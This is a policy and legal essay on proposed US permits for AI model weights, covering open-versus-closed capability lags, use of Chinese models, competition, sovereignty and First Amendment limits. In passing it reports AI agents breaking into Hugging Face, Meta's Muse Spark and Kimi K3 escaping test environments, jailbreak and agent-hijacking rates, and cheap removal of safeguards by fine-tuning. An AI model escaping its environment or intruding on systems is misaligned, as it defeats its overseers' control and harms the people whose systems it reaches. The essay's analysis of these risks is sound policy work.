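For researchers and people who defend computer systems, the main harm would be lost access to models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own servers. Permission to hold those weights would have come too late to help them if it had taken 60 days.

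### How far open models trail closed ones

A permit that covers only closed models can keep an ability from the public until someone publishes an open model that has it. Researchers measure this lag as the time between a leading model first reaching a given level of performance and an open model matching it.

Epoch AI estimated in January that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, cited the estimate in congressional testimony in April (Mahmood (2026)). It compares countries, not open and closed models, so it leaves out American open-weight models and doesn't isolate the Chinese ones that anyone can download. An average over three years is also a poor measure of the gap today.

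An estimate from the UK AI Security Institute, reported by the Manhattan Institute, is closer to what a permit agency would need. It finds that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as exploiting software flaws and breaking into web applications. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The estimate covers only cyber abilities, so the lag in biology could be quite different. Laboratories also use their best models internally before outsiders can test them, so open models may trail the best existing model by more than they trail the best one on sale.

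The House committees describe a case that fits the British range. In September, an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The committees don't name the developer, which presumably competes with Zhipu, so its claim needs independent confirmation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, but that ranking doesn't cover Mythos Preview.

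If the comparison is right, a permit requirement for closed models alone would have delayed access to Mythos-level capabilities only briefly. The Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models on June 12, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Even if the licence requirement had stayed in place forever, an open model would have matched Mythos about three months later.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) counts such a head start as useful only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers get a substitute. If defenders take six months on average, and those who haven't finished have the same chance of finishing each week, about 57 percent would finish within five months but only 28 percent within two.

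Requiring permits for closed models might lengthen the lag between leading developers and followers that rely on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A Chinese laboratory that distills an American model can't start until it has access to that model. Stricter identity checks on customers could slow such a laboratory, though not one that develops the same ability independently.

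The lag is also the wrong measure once frontier models are dangerous enough, because an open model that trails by seven months may already be capable enough that officials would have refused to let an American company publish it. CNAS (2026), a defence think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do and not only by how far behind they are. A permit agency should do the same.

### Who uses open weights now

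On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Stout (2026) writes in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that even sceptical observers rated it "pretty much on par" with the best publicly available models of early 2026. Commey gives K3 as an example of a staged or compute-intensive release, where people can use a model effectively only once they have both the weights and enough hardware to run them.

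Six days later, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions within hours. "Built" may overstate Fable's role, because Fable had been publicly available for only about 18 days in total before K3 came out. Unless Moonshot had other access to Fable or kept training K3 after July 16, Fable could have shaped only the last part of K3's training.

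Chinese models were popular in the United States before K3. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models. In August, 60 percent of the tokens Americans requested through it went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren (2026), who summarises the House report. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a similar figure from Bloomberg for American companies' use of Chinese models in July. By another estimate in the same article, that share was below 10 percent a year earlier.

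OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, though, because they are developers who shop around. Its data also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they may overstate the use of Chinese models. The committees stress the opposite error, and nobody knows which is larger. They say spending on such services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because a company that runs a downloaded model leaves no billing record there.

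Share of tokens is also a poor measure of share of revenue. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through a programming interface. If open models took 60 percent of the tokens and the remaining tokens each cost 30 times as much, open models would earn less than 5 percent of the revenue. The committees did not calculate what it costs a company to host a model itself, so the saving for businesses with private copies remains unknown.

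The report's case studies explain the choice better than the totals do:

- Anysphere makes the coding tool Cursor, and it built its own model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Quartz relays a report that the product came in at about a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Opus 4.6.
- Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support. It told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". It has also said that its use of Chinese models is limited and runs only through providers based in the United States.
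- DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. It treats what goes into and comes out of them as untrusted, and checks the model files' hashes.

The committees chose these companies because they used Chinese models, so the cases can't show how common the practice is. But the companies had ordinary commercial reasons for using the models, as the committees' chairmen conceded in a letter to DoorDash that mentions capability, lower cost and customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

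### Whether a domestic permit sends users abroad

Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train a frontier model, so they will build on whatever open models they can get. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* concludes that restricting American open releases would probably not slow China and would instead shift open AI users worldwide toward Chinese models.

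In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) treat three model releases as responses to the Commerce order that had cut off Anthropic's models days earlier. On June 13, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk.

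The advertising was surely a response, but Zhipu can't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order changed at most the model's release date and how the company described it. The timing of the wider shift to Chinese models also points to another cause. Those models already handled more than 45 percent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in April, two months before the order, according to the Manhattan Institute. Low prices and the lack of an equally good American open model had drawn those users without any permit law. The order may have sped up the shift, but nobody has measured by how much.

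A permit could still push more people toward Chinese models. American models made up 36.5 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 41 percent for Chinese ones, and some people who download American models would switch if American releases stopped. Fewer would switch because of a permit, since both model acts don't apply to most models. A company that uses a small open model to sort its email would see no change. Downloads are also not the same as products or deployment, as Just Security concedes.

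How much harm a switch does depends on the models involved. In 2025, the Commerce Department's CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely to be hijacked. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so switching from gpt-oss to DeepSeek would have made a user less safe. These results are old for this field, and a careful company can add its own protections, as DoorDash does. The Manhattan Institute, which reports the findings, also says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in any model.

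### Whether American law can follow them

Governments could respond by applying the rules to foreign models too. Mark MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that a ban on a dangerous open model could cover download platforms such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that run the model, which would force people to share and use it covertly.

There is good evidence that companies would obey a hosting or possession rule. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", though no law required it to. If risk alone can make a company consider dropping the Chinese model its main product is built on, a rule would lead many more companies to turn away from such models.

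For these companies, however, the rule would replace one harm with another. A company that can't lawfully use K3 and can't find an equally good American open model would have to pay more for access to a closed one. The rule would stop domestic users from shifting to foreign models, but only by denying them the cheaper option.

Such a rule would have much less effect on criminals, and almost none on foreigners. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks this autumn with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American possession permit would not have stopped the attack unless the attacker depended on an American host.

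Existing law also gives officials few relevant powers. Stout points out that putting a Chinese company on the Entity List restricts what Americans may export to it but doesn't stop them from downloading its public files. The emergency-powers statute behind many sanctions exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 TikTok restrictions. A hosting rule would probably need a new act of Congress.

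MacCarthy accepts that users and companies outside American jurisdiction are the real difficulty, and proposes an agreement with China on narrow technical risks. He also suggests making safety reviews a condition of access to the American market. This would put little pressure on a laboratory that gives its model away, though the pressure may be growing. The House committees note that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, which means the laboratories could lose American revenue if they were denied access.

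The Chinese government has conflicting aims for open release. The State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which is a reason to keep publishing models. But the government has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and its draft export rules would cover some of them. An agreement limited to restrictions China was already considering would be easier to reach than one requiring it to give up its whole open-source strategy, but it would still leave out laboratories in every other country.

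Commey offers a way to work out whom a domestic restriction would delay in the meantime. In his model, each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute for the withheld model. The probability that a group still has none after t years is

e^(−λt)

where 1/λ is the group's average wait in years. This is also the share of the model's usefulness that a public release would add for the group at that date. His baseline gives these results after one year:

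| Group | Assumed average wait | Still without a substitute after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers, such as states | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | So long that few ever find one | Nearly 100% |

With these numbers, withholding a model delays opportunists most, then defenders, then states. Commey notes that this doesn't make release the better choice, because the result also depends on how much damage each group would do. Each of the four release policies he compares is best under some assumptions. The waiting times are his own starting values, not measurements.

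The model also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently. A foreign open-weight release breaks that assumption, because attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. If the release comes five months after the American model, the restriction will have held back opportunists for five months and defenders for nearly as long. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends mainly on how many opportunists could have used the American model and what they could have done with it.

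### Whether licensing entrenches large firms

Start-ups and some very large companies agree that restrictions would favour the leading laboratories. On July 22, more than 200 start-ups calling themselves the Little Tech Association told Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Lutnick in a letter that restricting access to foreign models could create a monopoly among AI giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter supporting open weights. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists 32 signatories, including OpenAI, but IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies lobbying for more restrictions.

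The signatories admit that open weights carry risks, but they argue that relying only on closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology with a few providers. Many of them would also profit from open weights. Nvidia sells chips for running downloaded models, and Microsoft rents out computers for the same purpose. The signatories may still be right, but their agreement is not independent evidence for their argument.

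Stout expects a ban on open-weight models to legally protect a small group of American firms from price competition. The economic mechanism is plausible, because any company with servers can sell access to a published model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing. A closed model's developer decides who may sell it.

The price data are consistent with that account but don't prove it. Part of the gap between Chinese and American prices comes from competition among hosts, and part from support unrelated to openness. The House committees say state funds and subsidised computing help the leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Some of the cheap models are also smaller. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. No country has run a permit system like the one in the model acts, so nobody has observed its effect on competition.

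Arithmetic supports the narrower claim that fixed costs weigh more on small developers. The start-up would spend $4.6 million on security and testing, over half the cost of its $8 million training run. For a developer that spends $1 billion, the same amount is less than half a percent of spending. The large developer would need more guards and tests, but even ten times the cost would be under 5 percent of its spending.

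The 2025 act avoids this with its $1 billion exemption, which could even help the leaders' challengers, since they would release models without waiting. The danger to competition is greater where no publisher of weights, whatever its size, can meet a condition, such as keeping the power to shut down every copy. Customers would then lose the competing hosts.

### Competing plans for American open models

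The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wants lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It says companies across industry sectors benefit from them, including through lower costs (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The experience of Airbnb and Cursor supports the claim about costs. Lower costs are a good reason not to restrict ordinary models, but a much weaker reason to publish a model that can write its own exploits.

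The House committees recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want a national open-weight programme with public computing power, shared testing facilities and government customers. American open-weight developers would get lawful access to closed frontier models for training. Uren considers the domestic programme the best idea in the committees' report, and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate the part that amounts to legal distillation.

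The Manhattan Institute instead proposes offering leading laboratories antitrust protection in exchange for open-weight releases. The laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour, which would legally protect them when they cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. Under the proposal, a laboratory that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. Developers could then plan around American releases, which are now voluntary and irregular.

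The institute admits that the releases would have to be good enough to beat Chinese models and safe enough to publish, without threatening the laboratories' own businesses, and that the range of suitable models may be narrow. If Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by five months, an American laboratory has to publish a model within about five months of its closed release to compete on ability. A model published after a year would be seven months behind the Chinese models.

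That is also roughly when the marginal risk of publication is lowest, so the schedule could depend on an event instead of a date. The laboratory would have to publish once testers confirmed that a foreign open-weight model matched the American one, including in its dangerous abilities. The drawback is that American open models would never lead. The proposal also relies on laboratories wanting the safe harbour enough to claim it, since one that didn't would have no obligation to the public.

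MacCarthy would make review compulsory and impose the same duties on open and closed models. He cites Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. It got out because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy rightly argues that a developer's plan to give a model away should not exempt the model from the tests. Security researchers say Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not intrude on anyone else's site.

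Gomes (2026) is less convincing when he compares the safeguards on open and closed models. He notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that fine-tuning can strip them from closed models too, and cites an experiment in which researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI could then block such examples or close the account. A developer can do neither once it has published a model's weights, so the model should have to pass the same review with its safeguards removed.

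Although their politics differ, MacCarthy's plan and the safe harbour both call for independent tests before publication. If a laboratory preferred to keep its weights private, MacCarthy would allow it to do so once its model passed, whereas the safe harbour would require it to publish them.

### Countries without a frontier laboratory

Most countries could not replace open-weight models with models of their own. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. He also cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else. A government without such hardware can still download a smaller open model, run it on conventional servers and adapt it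 to its own language and laws.

He argues that if rich countries restrict open weights without offering an alternative, demand will move to unsupervised tools, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules. His evidence is indirect. It includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. These examples show that people evade chip controls and office chatbot rules, but not what a health ministry would do if an American laboratory stopped publishing its weights.

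The June shutdown more strongly supports the part of his argument about dependence. Foreign customers lost Anthropic's models in one evening through no fault of their own, and a downloaded model would have kept running. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that smaller states should combine several protections: negotiated guarantees of access, the capacity to run models at home, open weights as a hedge, and regional pooling of resources. *Thomson* (2026) goes further and proposes that countries keep training open models themselves, treating sovereignty as a matter of degree.

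Open weights protect a country from being cut off by a supplier, but not from falling behind, because further training needs chips, which most countries import. Gomes accepts that the file that gives a poor country independence also lets anyone remove the model's safeguards. He would put the controls in the hardware, using chips that can verify what they are running. Billions of dollars' worth of older chips lack this feature, as he acknowledges, so for years hardware controls could only supplement decisions about whether to publish weights.

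An American permit would harm these countries less than claimed as long as it applied only to the most dangerous models, because a tax office or a school system rarely needs one. Cyber defence is the exception, because a bank in Nairobi faces the same attackers as a bank in New York. The harm would also be much greater if China adopted its draft export rules at the same time. Countries that now choose between American and Chinese weights could then get the weights of the strongest models from neither, and would have to rely on hosted services that either government could switch off.

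## Constitutional limits on licensing model weights

If a US agency refused to let a developer publish its model weights, the developer would probably sue under the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. To win, it would have to persuade a court that publishing weights is speech and that the permit rule fails the test for restrictions on that kind of speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how a licensing scheme for frontier models would fare, and notes that the Supreme Court has never decided whether even ordinary software is speech. Its analysis is detailed but tentative, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) presents it as a starting point for later research, outside the expertise of the technical group that supervised it.

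### From encryption code to model weights

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code along with a paper about it. US export rules covered encryption, so he needed permission from the State Department, which refused. A federal district court ruled that the source code was speech, and thought the same of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed about source code, reasoning that cryptographers use it to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It expressly declined to rule on object code.

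The appeals court's opinion has no legal force because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government settled before they could rule (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). But other courts followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers exchange ideas through it, and added that courts should also consider what the code does. A year later, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted the program's function.

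To win, a developer therefore has to show that people use weights to express something, not just that weights are a kind of code. Even then, the government may be able to regulate what the weights do.

### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks model weights clearly aren't speech. People write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody reads weights, which are billions of numbers that even an expert can't interpret without running the model or analysing it with other software. He compares weights to object code because their main use is to make a machine do something.

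A developer could reply that weights communicate how the model works. Rozenshtein answers with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how the padlock works, but that doesn't make every padlock speech, because by that reasoning robbing a bank would be speech about bank robbery.

Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion about weights, but they argue that the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. On this view, an agency could restrict the weights file with much less legal risk than a paper explaining how to train a similar model.

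Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, also distinguishes algorithms from weights, but he argues that weights deserve the stronger protection. Algorithms are instructions, and courts have let the government restrict instructions for evading taxes or making drugs. Weights, he argues, are data that represent an enormous collection of human speech. Like a newspaper editor, the developer chose what went into the collection and how much each part would count. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive activity.

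He also argues that the First Amendment can protect weights even though nobody can read them, because it protects the music on a compact disc and nobody can read the disc's pits either.

The comparison with a disc is imperfect, because a disc plays back recorded music while a model responds to its user's requests and can produce ideas its developer never had. Paradis accepts that weights abstract their data much further than a disc does, but doubts that this difference matters under existing doctrine. The editorial argument is harder to dismiss because developers do make editorial choices, but it fits a model built to express a point of view better than one built to answer every kind of question. It also covers only language models. Paradis would give a model trained on protein structures no more protection than other scientific data, so a permit for specialised biology models would face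 a weaker challenge.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about the file itself, but he concedes that people may have a right to *use* models, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. That concession could matter more in practice. He thinks a right to use models seldom protects weights, since most people use hosted models and never need the file. But some users do need it, as Hugging Face's staff did after the July attack. If an agency refused both publication and hosted access, nobody could use the model.

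A right to use models is stronger if their outputs are speech, but scholars also disagree about whether they are. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive ideas regardless of the source, and because developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and guardrails. In *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison argue that virtually none of the output of general-purpose models is protected speech, though more directed models might get some protection. Mark and Scher take a middle position, expecting courts to protect text that a person uses a model to create, as an amplified form of that person's speech, without giving the model rights of its own.

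### What the government would have to prove

The government's burden depends on whether a court considers the permit rule content-based or content-neutral. A rule is content-based if it restricts speech because of its subject or message. Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules and intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral ones.

| How a court classifies the rule | What the government must show |
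|---|---|
| No restriction on speech | A rational reason for the rule |
| Content-neutral restriction | A substantial relation to an important interest |
| Content-based restriction | Narrow tailoring to a compelling interest |
| Court order or ban that stops a particular publication | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

Mark and Scher expect a permit scheme to contain both content-based and content-neutral rules. A limit on training computation applies regardless of what a model says. But the result of a test for whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen depends on the text it produces, so a court could call the test content-based even though its purpose is to prevent an attack.

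The permit might survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even when the help was training in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the case would help a government defend the permit if its concern were AI-assisted biological weapons. They think it would help less if the concern were a model escaping human control, which some judges may find too abstract.

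The government would probably find it harder to show that a licensing law is narrowly tailored than to show that its interest is sufficient. A narrowly tailored law restricts neither much more nor much less speech than its purpose requires. The 2024 model act covers models merely because they are near the frontier, so it would restrict some that turn out to be harmless. The 2025 act restricts too little, because its $1 billion exemption excludes a small company's model however dangerous it is. The foreign supply of open weights makes both acts harder to defend, because a developer could ask what the government gains by suppressing a model when people can download an equally dangerous one from China. An agency could answer if it measured marginal risk before each refusal, but not if it relied on FLOP counts.

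### The 2024 act's procedure before a judge

A prior restraint forbids speech before it happens, unless an official allows it. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because the public never gets to hear the speech and judge it. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a district court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after another newspaper published similar material. A restraint on weights could similarly lose its purpose if a foreign laboratory released a comparable model during the lawsuit.

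Mark and Scher classify licensing as an administrative prior restraint, which courts tolerate if the scheme has clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, October 2026) proposes building First Amendment protections into any regime that licenses weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is a good approach for drafters because the law has a chance of surviving if courts decide that weights are speech, and if they decide otherwise, developers still get a fairer procedure and the agency loses little.

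The 2024 act's weakest point would be its standards for granting permits. In 1969, the Supreme Court struck down the application of a Birmingham, Alabama, parade ordinance that let officials refuse a permit on grounds as broad as "public welfare" and "morals". The act's rubrics are more specific, and officials would have to explain why they left out a listed precaution. But the act sets no passing score, so an applicant could not tell in advance what it had to achieve. Officials could also take points off for an applicant's reputation. They could therefore punish a developer for criticising the government without mentioning the criticism. Congress could solve these problems by setting passing requirements in advance and dropping reputation as a factor.

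The draft act does set a deadline of sixty days. In 1990 the Supreme Court faulted Dallas for licensing adult businesses under rules that let officials delay an inspection indefinitely. Sixty days would be long for a parade permit, but it is not obviously too long for testing a frontier model. A court would be more troubled that the draft lets the agency miss the deadline, and that a developer might have to wait through several sixty-day periods in a row.

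An applicant denied a permit could go to the appeals board and then to court. Whether that judicial review is adequate depends on how fast the board works, because a developer's lead may last only months. The act also lets a second official challenge an approval, which could prolong the wait, and the developer would need to know the deadline for that challenge.

The burden of proof creates a deeper conflict. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must prove a film is unprotected, and must either allow it or go to court quickly. The 2024 act would instead make the developer show that its model is robustly aligned. Permits are proposed largely because nobody can yet prove whether a new model is dangerous, so shifting the burden to the government would defeat much of their purpose. Three justices in the Dallas case would have spared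 the city this burden, since a business that needs a licence to open has a strong incentive to go to court itself. A company with a $100 million model has at least as strong an incentive, so a court might accept the same exception here.

A workable compromise would divide the burden of proof between the developer and the agency. The developer would have to provide the model and its test results, which only it can do. To refuse a permit, the agency would then have to identify a dangerous ability and defend its evidence before a judge within a fixed time. The House's FRONTIER Act already requires the government to prove its case at a hearing for emergency orders. An agency could apply the same rule before release, which is when it matters for open weights.

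The government might avoid some of these requirements by persuading a court that the permit is content-neutral. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that Chicago did not need *Freedman*'s procedures to license large events in its parks, because the rules did not depend on what people said there. The standards still had to be clear enough for a court to review.

### The three permits are not equally exposed

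Of the three, the training permit looks most like a rule about conduct. A developer training a model privately has not yet communicated anything, and the government could require security, a compute budget and a plan to halt the run without examining any text. Paradis would still apply strict scrutiny to laws that target the size or development of language models. He has some support in a 1983 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers. But that tax singled out the press, whereas a FLOP threshold applies equally to language models and weather models.

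Conditions on training data are riskier. Ordering a laboratory to leave out certain biological documents restricts what a model may learn, whereas asking which ones it left out only requests information. Barthold counts the choice of training data among the developer's protected editorial decisions. A court might accept an order confined to laboratory instructions for weapons, but it would be much less likely to accept one that covered "harmful ideologies".

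The deployment permit's alignment factor raises a similar problem. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) warn that the First Amendment is an obstacle to regulating the documents in which developers set out their models' values. An agency's test is easier to defend if it measures whether a model resists shutdown or can break into a computer than if it measures whether the model has good values. A developer might object even to a narrow test, arguing that training a model to pass it changes what the model says on other subjects. Mark and Scher cite research in which training models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious in unrelated conversations.

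Publishing the weights looks most like speech, because the developer makes a file available to anyone, often with a scientific paper. The government could point out that the developer can still publish the paper, release the source code and offer hosted access. Those alternatives would help the government under intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to leave people other ways to communicate, but they would not fully replace the weights for a researcher who needs to study the model's inner workings. Rozenshtein also allows for the rare developer that posts weights to protest regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and restricted no more speech than necessary.

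A possession permit restricts people who may not intend to communicate anything. That may not matter much if weights are only a tool, since the government already requires permits to possess other dangerous things, but if weights are speech, the possession permit could be the hardest to defend. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home, although it could punish people who distributed them. The Court later allowed states to ban private possession of child sexual abuse images, because producing and circulating them harms real children. The government would have to show that a private copy of a general-purpose model is more like those images than like the films in *Stanley*, even when its owner uses it only for a harmless task such as sorting email.

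In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. An American who had to apply before downloading a Chinese model could challenge that requirement on similar grounds, though it is disputed whether weights are speech, as the propaganda plainly was.

These difficulties are another reason to limit a possession permit to unpublished weights held by companies. Companies usually try to keep such weights secret, so the government would not be stopping anyone from speaking. They would still have a right to fair treatment. Mark writes that the government must define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A statute could define that interest as beginning when the permit is issued, so officials would need to give notice and a hearing before revoking the permit, except in an emergency.

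### What courts have ruled

Two recent decisions bear on these questions, although neither concerned a permit for weights. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot company for her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a developer can't assume constitutional protection just because its product produces sentences.

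The other decision concerned Anthropic's own speech. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly disagreeing about military uses of its models. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she also found a due process violation and permanently barred the government's measures against the company, including the Defense Department's designation of it as a supply chain risk. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but officials' own words persuaded her that they wanted to make an example of the company and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model.

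A developer could use that reasoning against a permit refusal if it had evidence of the officials' motives. Open-ended permit factors such as reputation would make that evidence harder to find. The ruling also may not last. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*, the government could appeal, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had already declined to suspend the designation in a separate case, citing deference to military decisions during a conflict with Iran.

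### Why an agency would need a new statute

Even a permit requirement that satisfied the First Amendment would need legal authority. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine to hold that the Environmental Protection Agency's general power to set emission standards did not let it push power plants from coal toward other sources of electricity. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves and stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous ones.

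Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI models would be a major question, and they find that no existing agency has the power to do it. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate AI in medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration can regulate it in aircraft, but neither can decide whether a general-purpose model may exist. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to require reports from developers, is a poor substitute because Congress wrote it to secure supplies of scarce goods for national defence, whereas weights are not scarce and a permit would restrict their supply.

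Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball disagree about much of AI policy, but they accept that the executive branch lacks clear authority to make developers submit models for vetting before release. They discussed the reasons on Scaling Laws, a legal podcast.

The 2024 act would solve this problem, because it creates an agency and lists what that agency may license. The agency would still have to follow the ordinary procedure for writing rules. White House review of a significant draft rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final version 90 more. Those steps can take 240 days, not counting the time officials need to draft the rule and answer comments. By then, open models may have caught up with the closed models the rule was written for. Congress could waive some of the steps or set a shorter deadline. Exceptions already exist for emergencies and foreign affairs,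 but an agency that relied on them for routine updates would risk a lawsuit each time.

### Licences under export law

Export law gives the Commerce Department authority over some transfers of weights, such as a private copy sent to a laboratory in Beijing. Courts have also been unreceptive to free-speech claims in export cases. In 2008, a federal court in Arizona let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, despite his argument that code is speech.

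The June 2026 letter to Anthropic went much further, because it required a licence to serve foreign users anywhere and in practice took the models away from Americans too. A challenger could argue that Commerce had used its power over exports to decide whether an important domestic product could stay on the market, and that Congress had never clearly authorised this. After *Loper Bright*, the court would decide for itself whether hosted access is an export. It might still give some weight to Commerce's view, depending partly on how consistent that view had been. Commerce's position is weaker on this point because its earlier advisory opinions suggested that hosted access was not an export.

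The government would answer that the letter concerned two models and a security threat, not the whole industry, and that courts usually defer more to the executive in foreign affairs. A court might uphold a short, well-documented restriction on a particular model on those grounds, but they would be a weak defence of a standing system in which every developer needs approval before release.

An export licence for *publishing* weights would be the most vulnerable to challenge. The developer could argue that Congress had not clearly authorised it, that the department's own rules exclude published technology, and that it was a prior restraint imposed by private letter, with no public standard and no deadline. Bernstein's case also began with an export licence for something he wanted to publish. If Commerce required such a licence for weights, the courts would have an unusually good opportunity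 to decide whether weights are speech, on facts that favour the developer.
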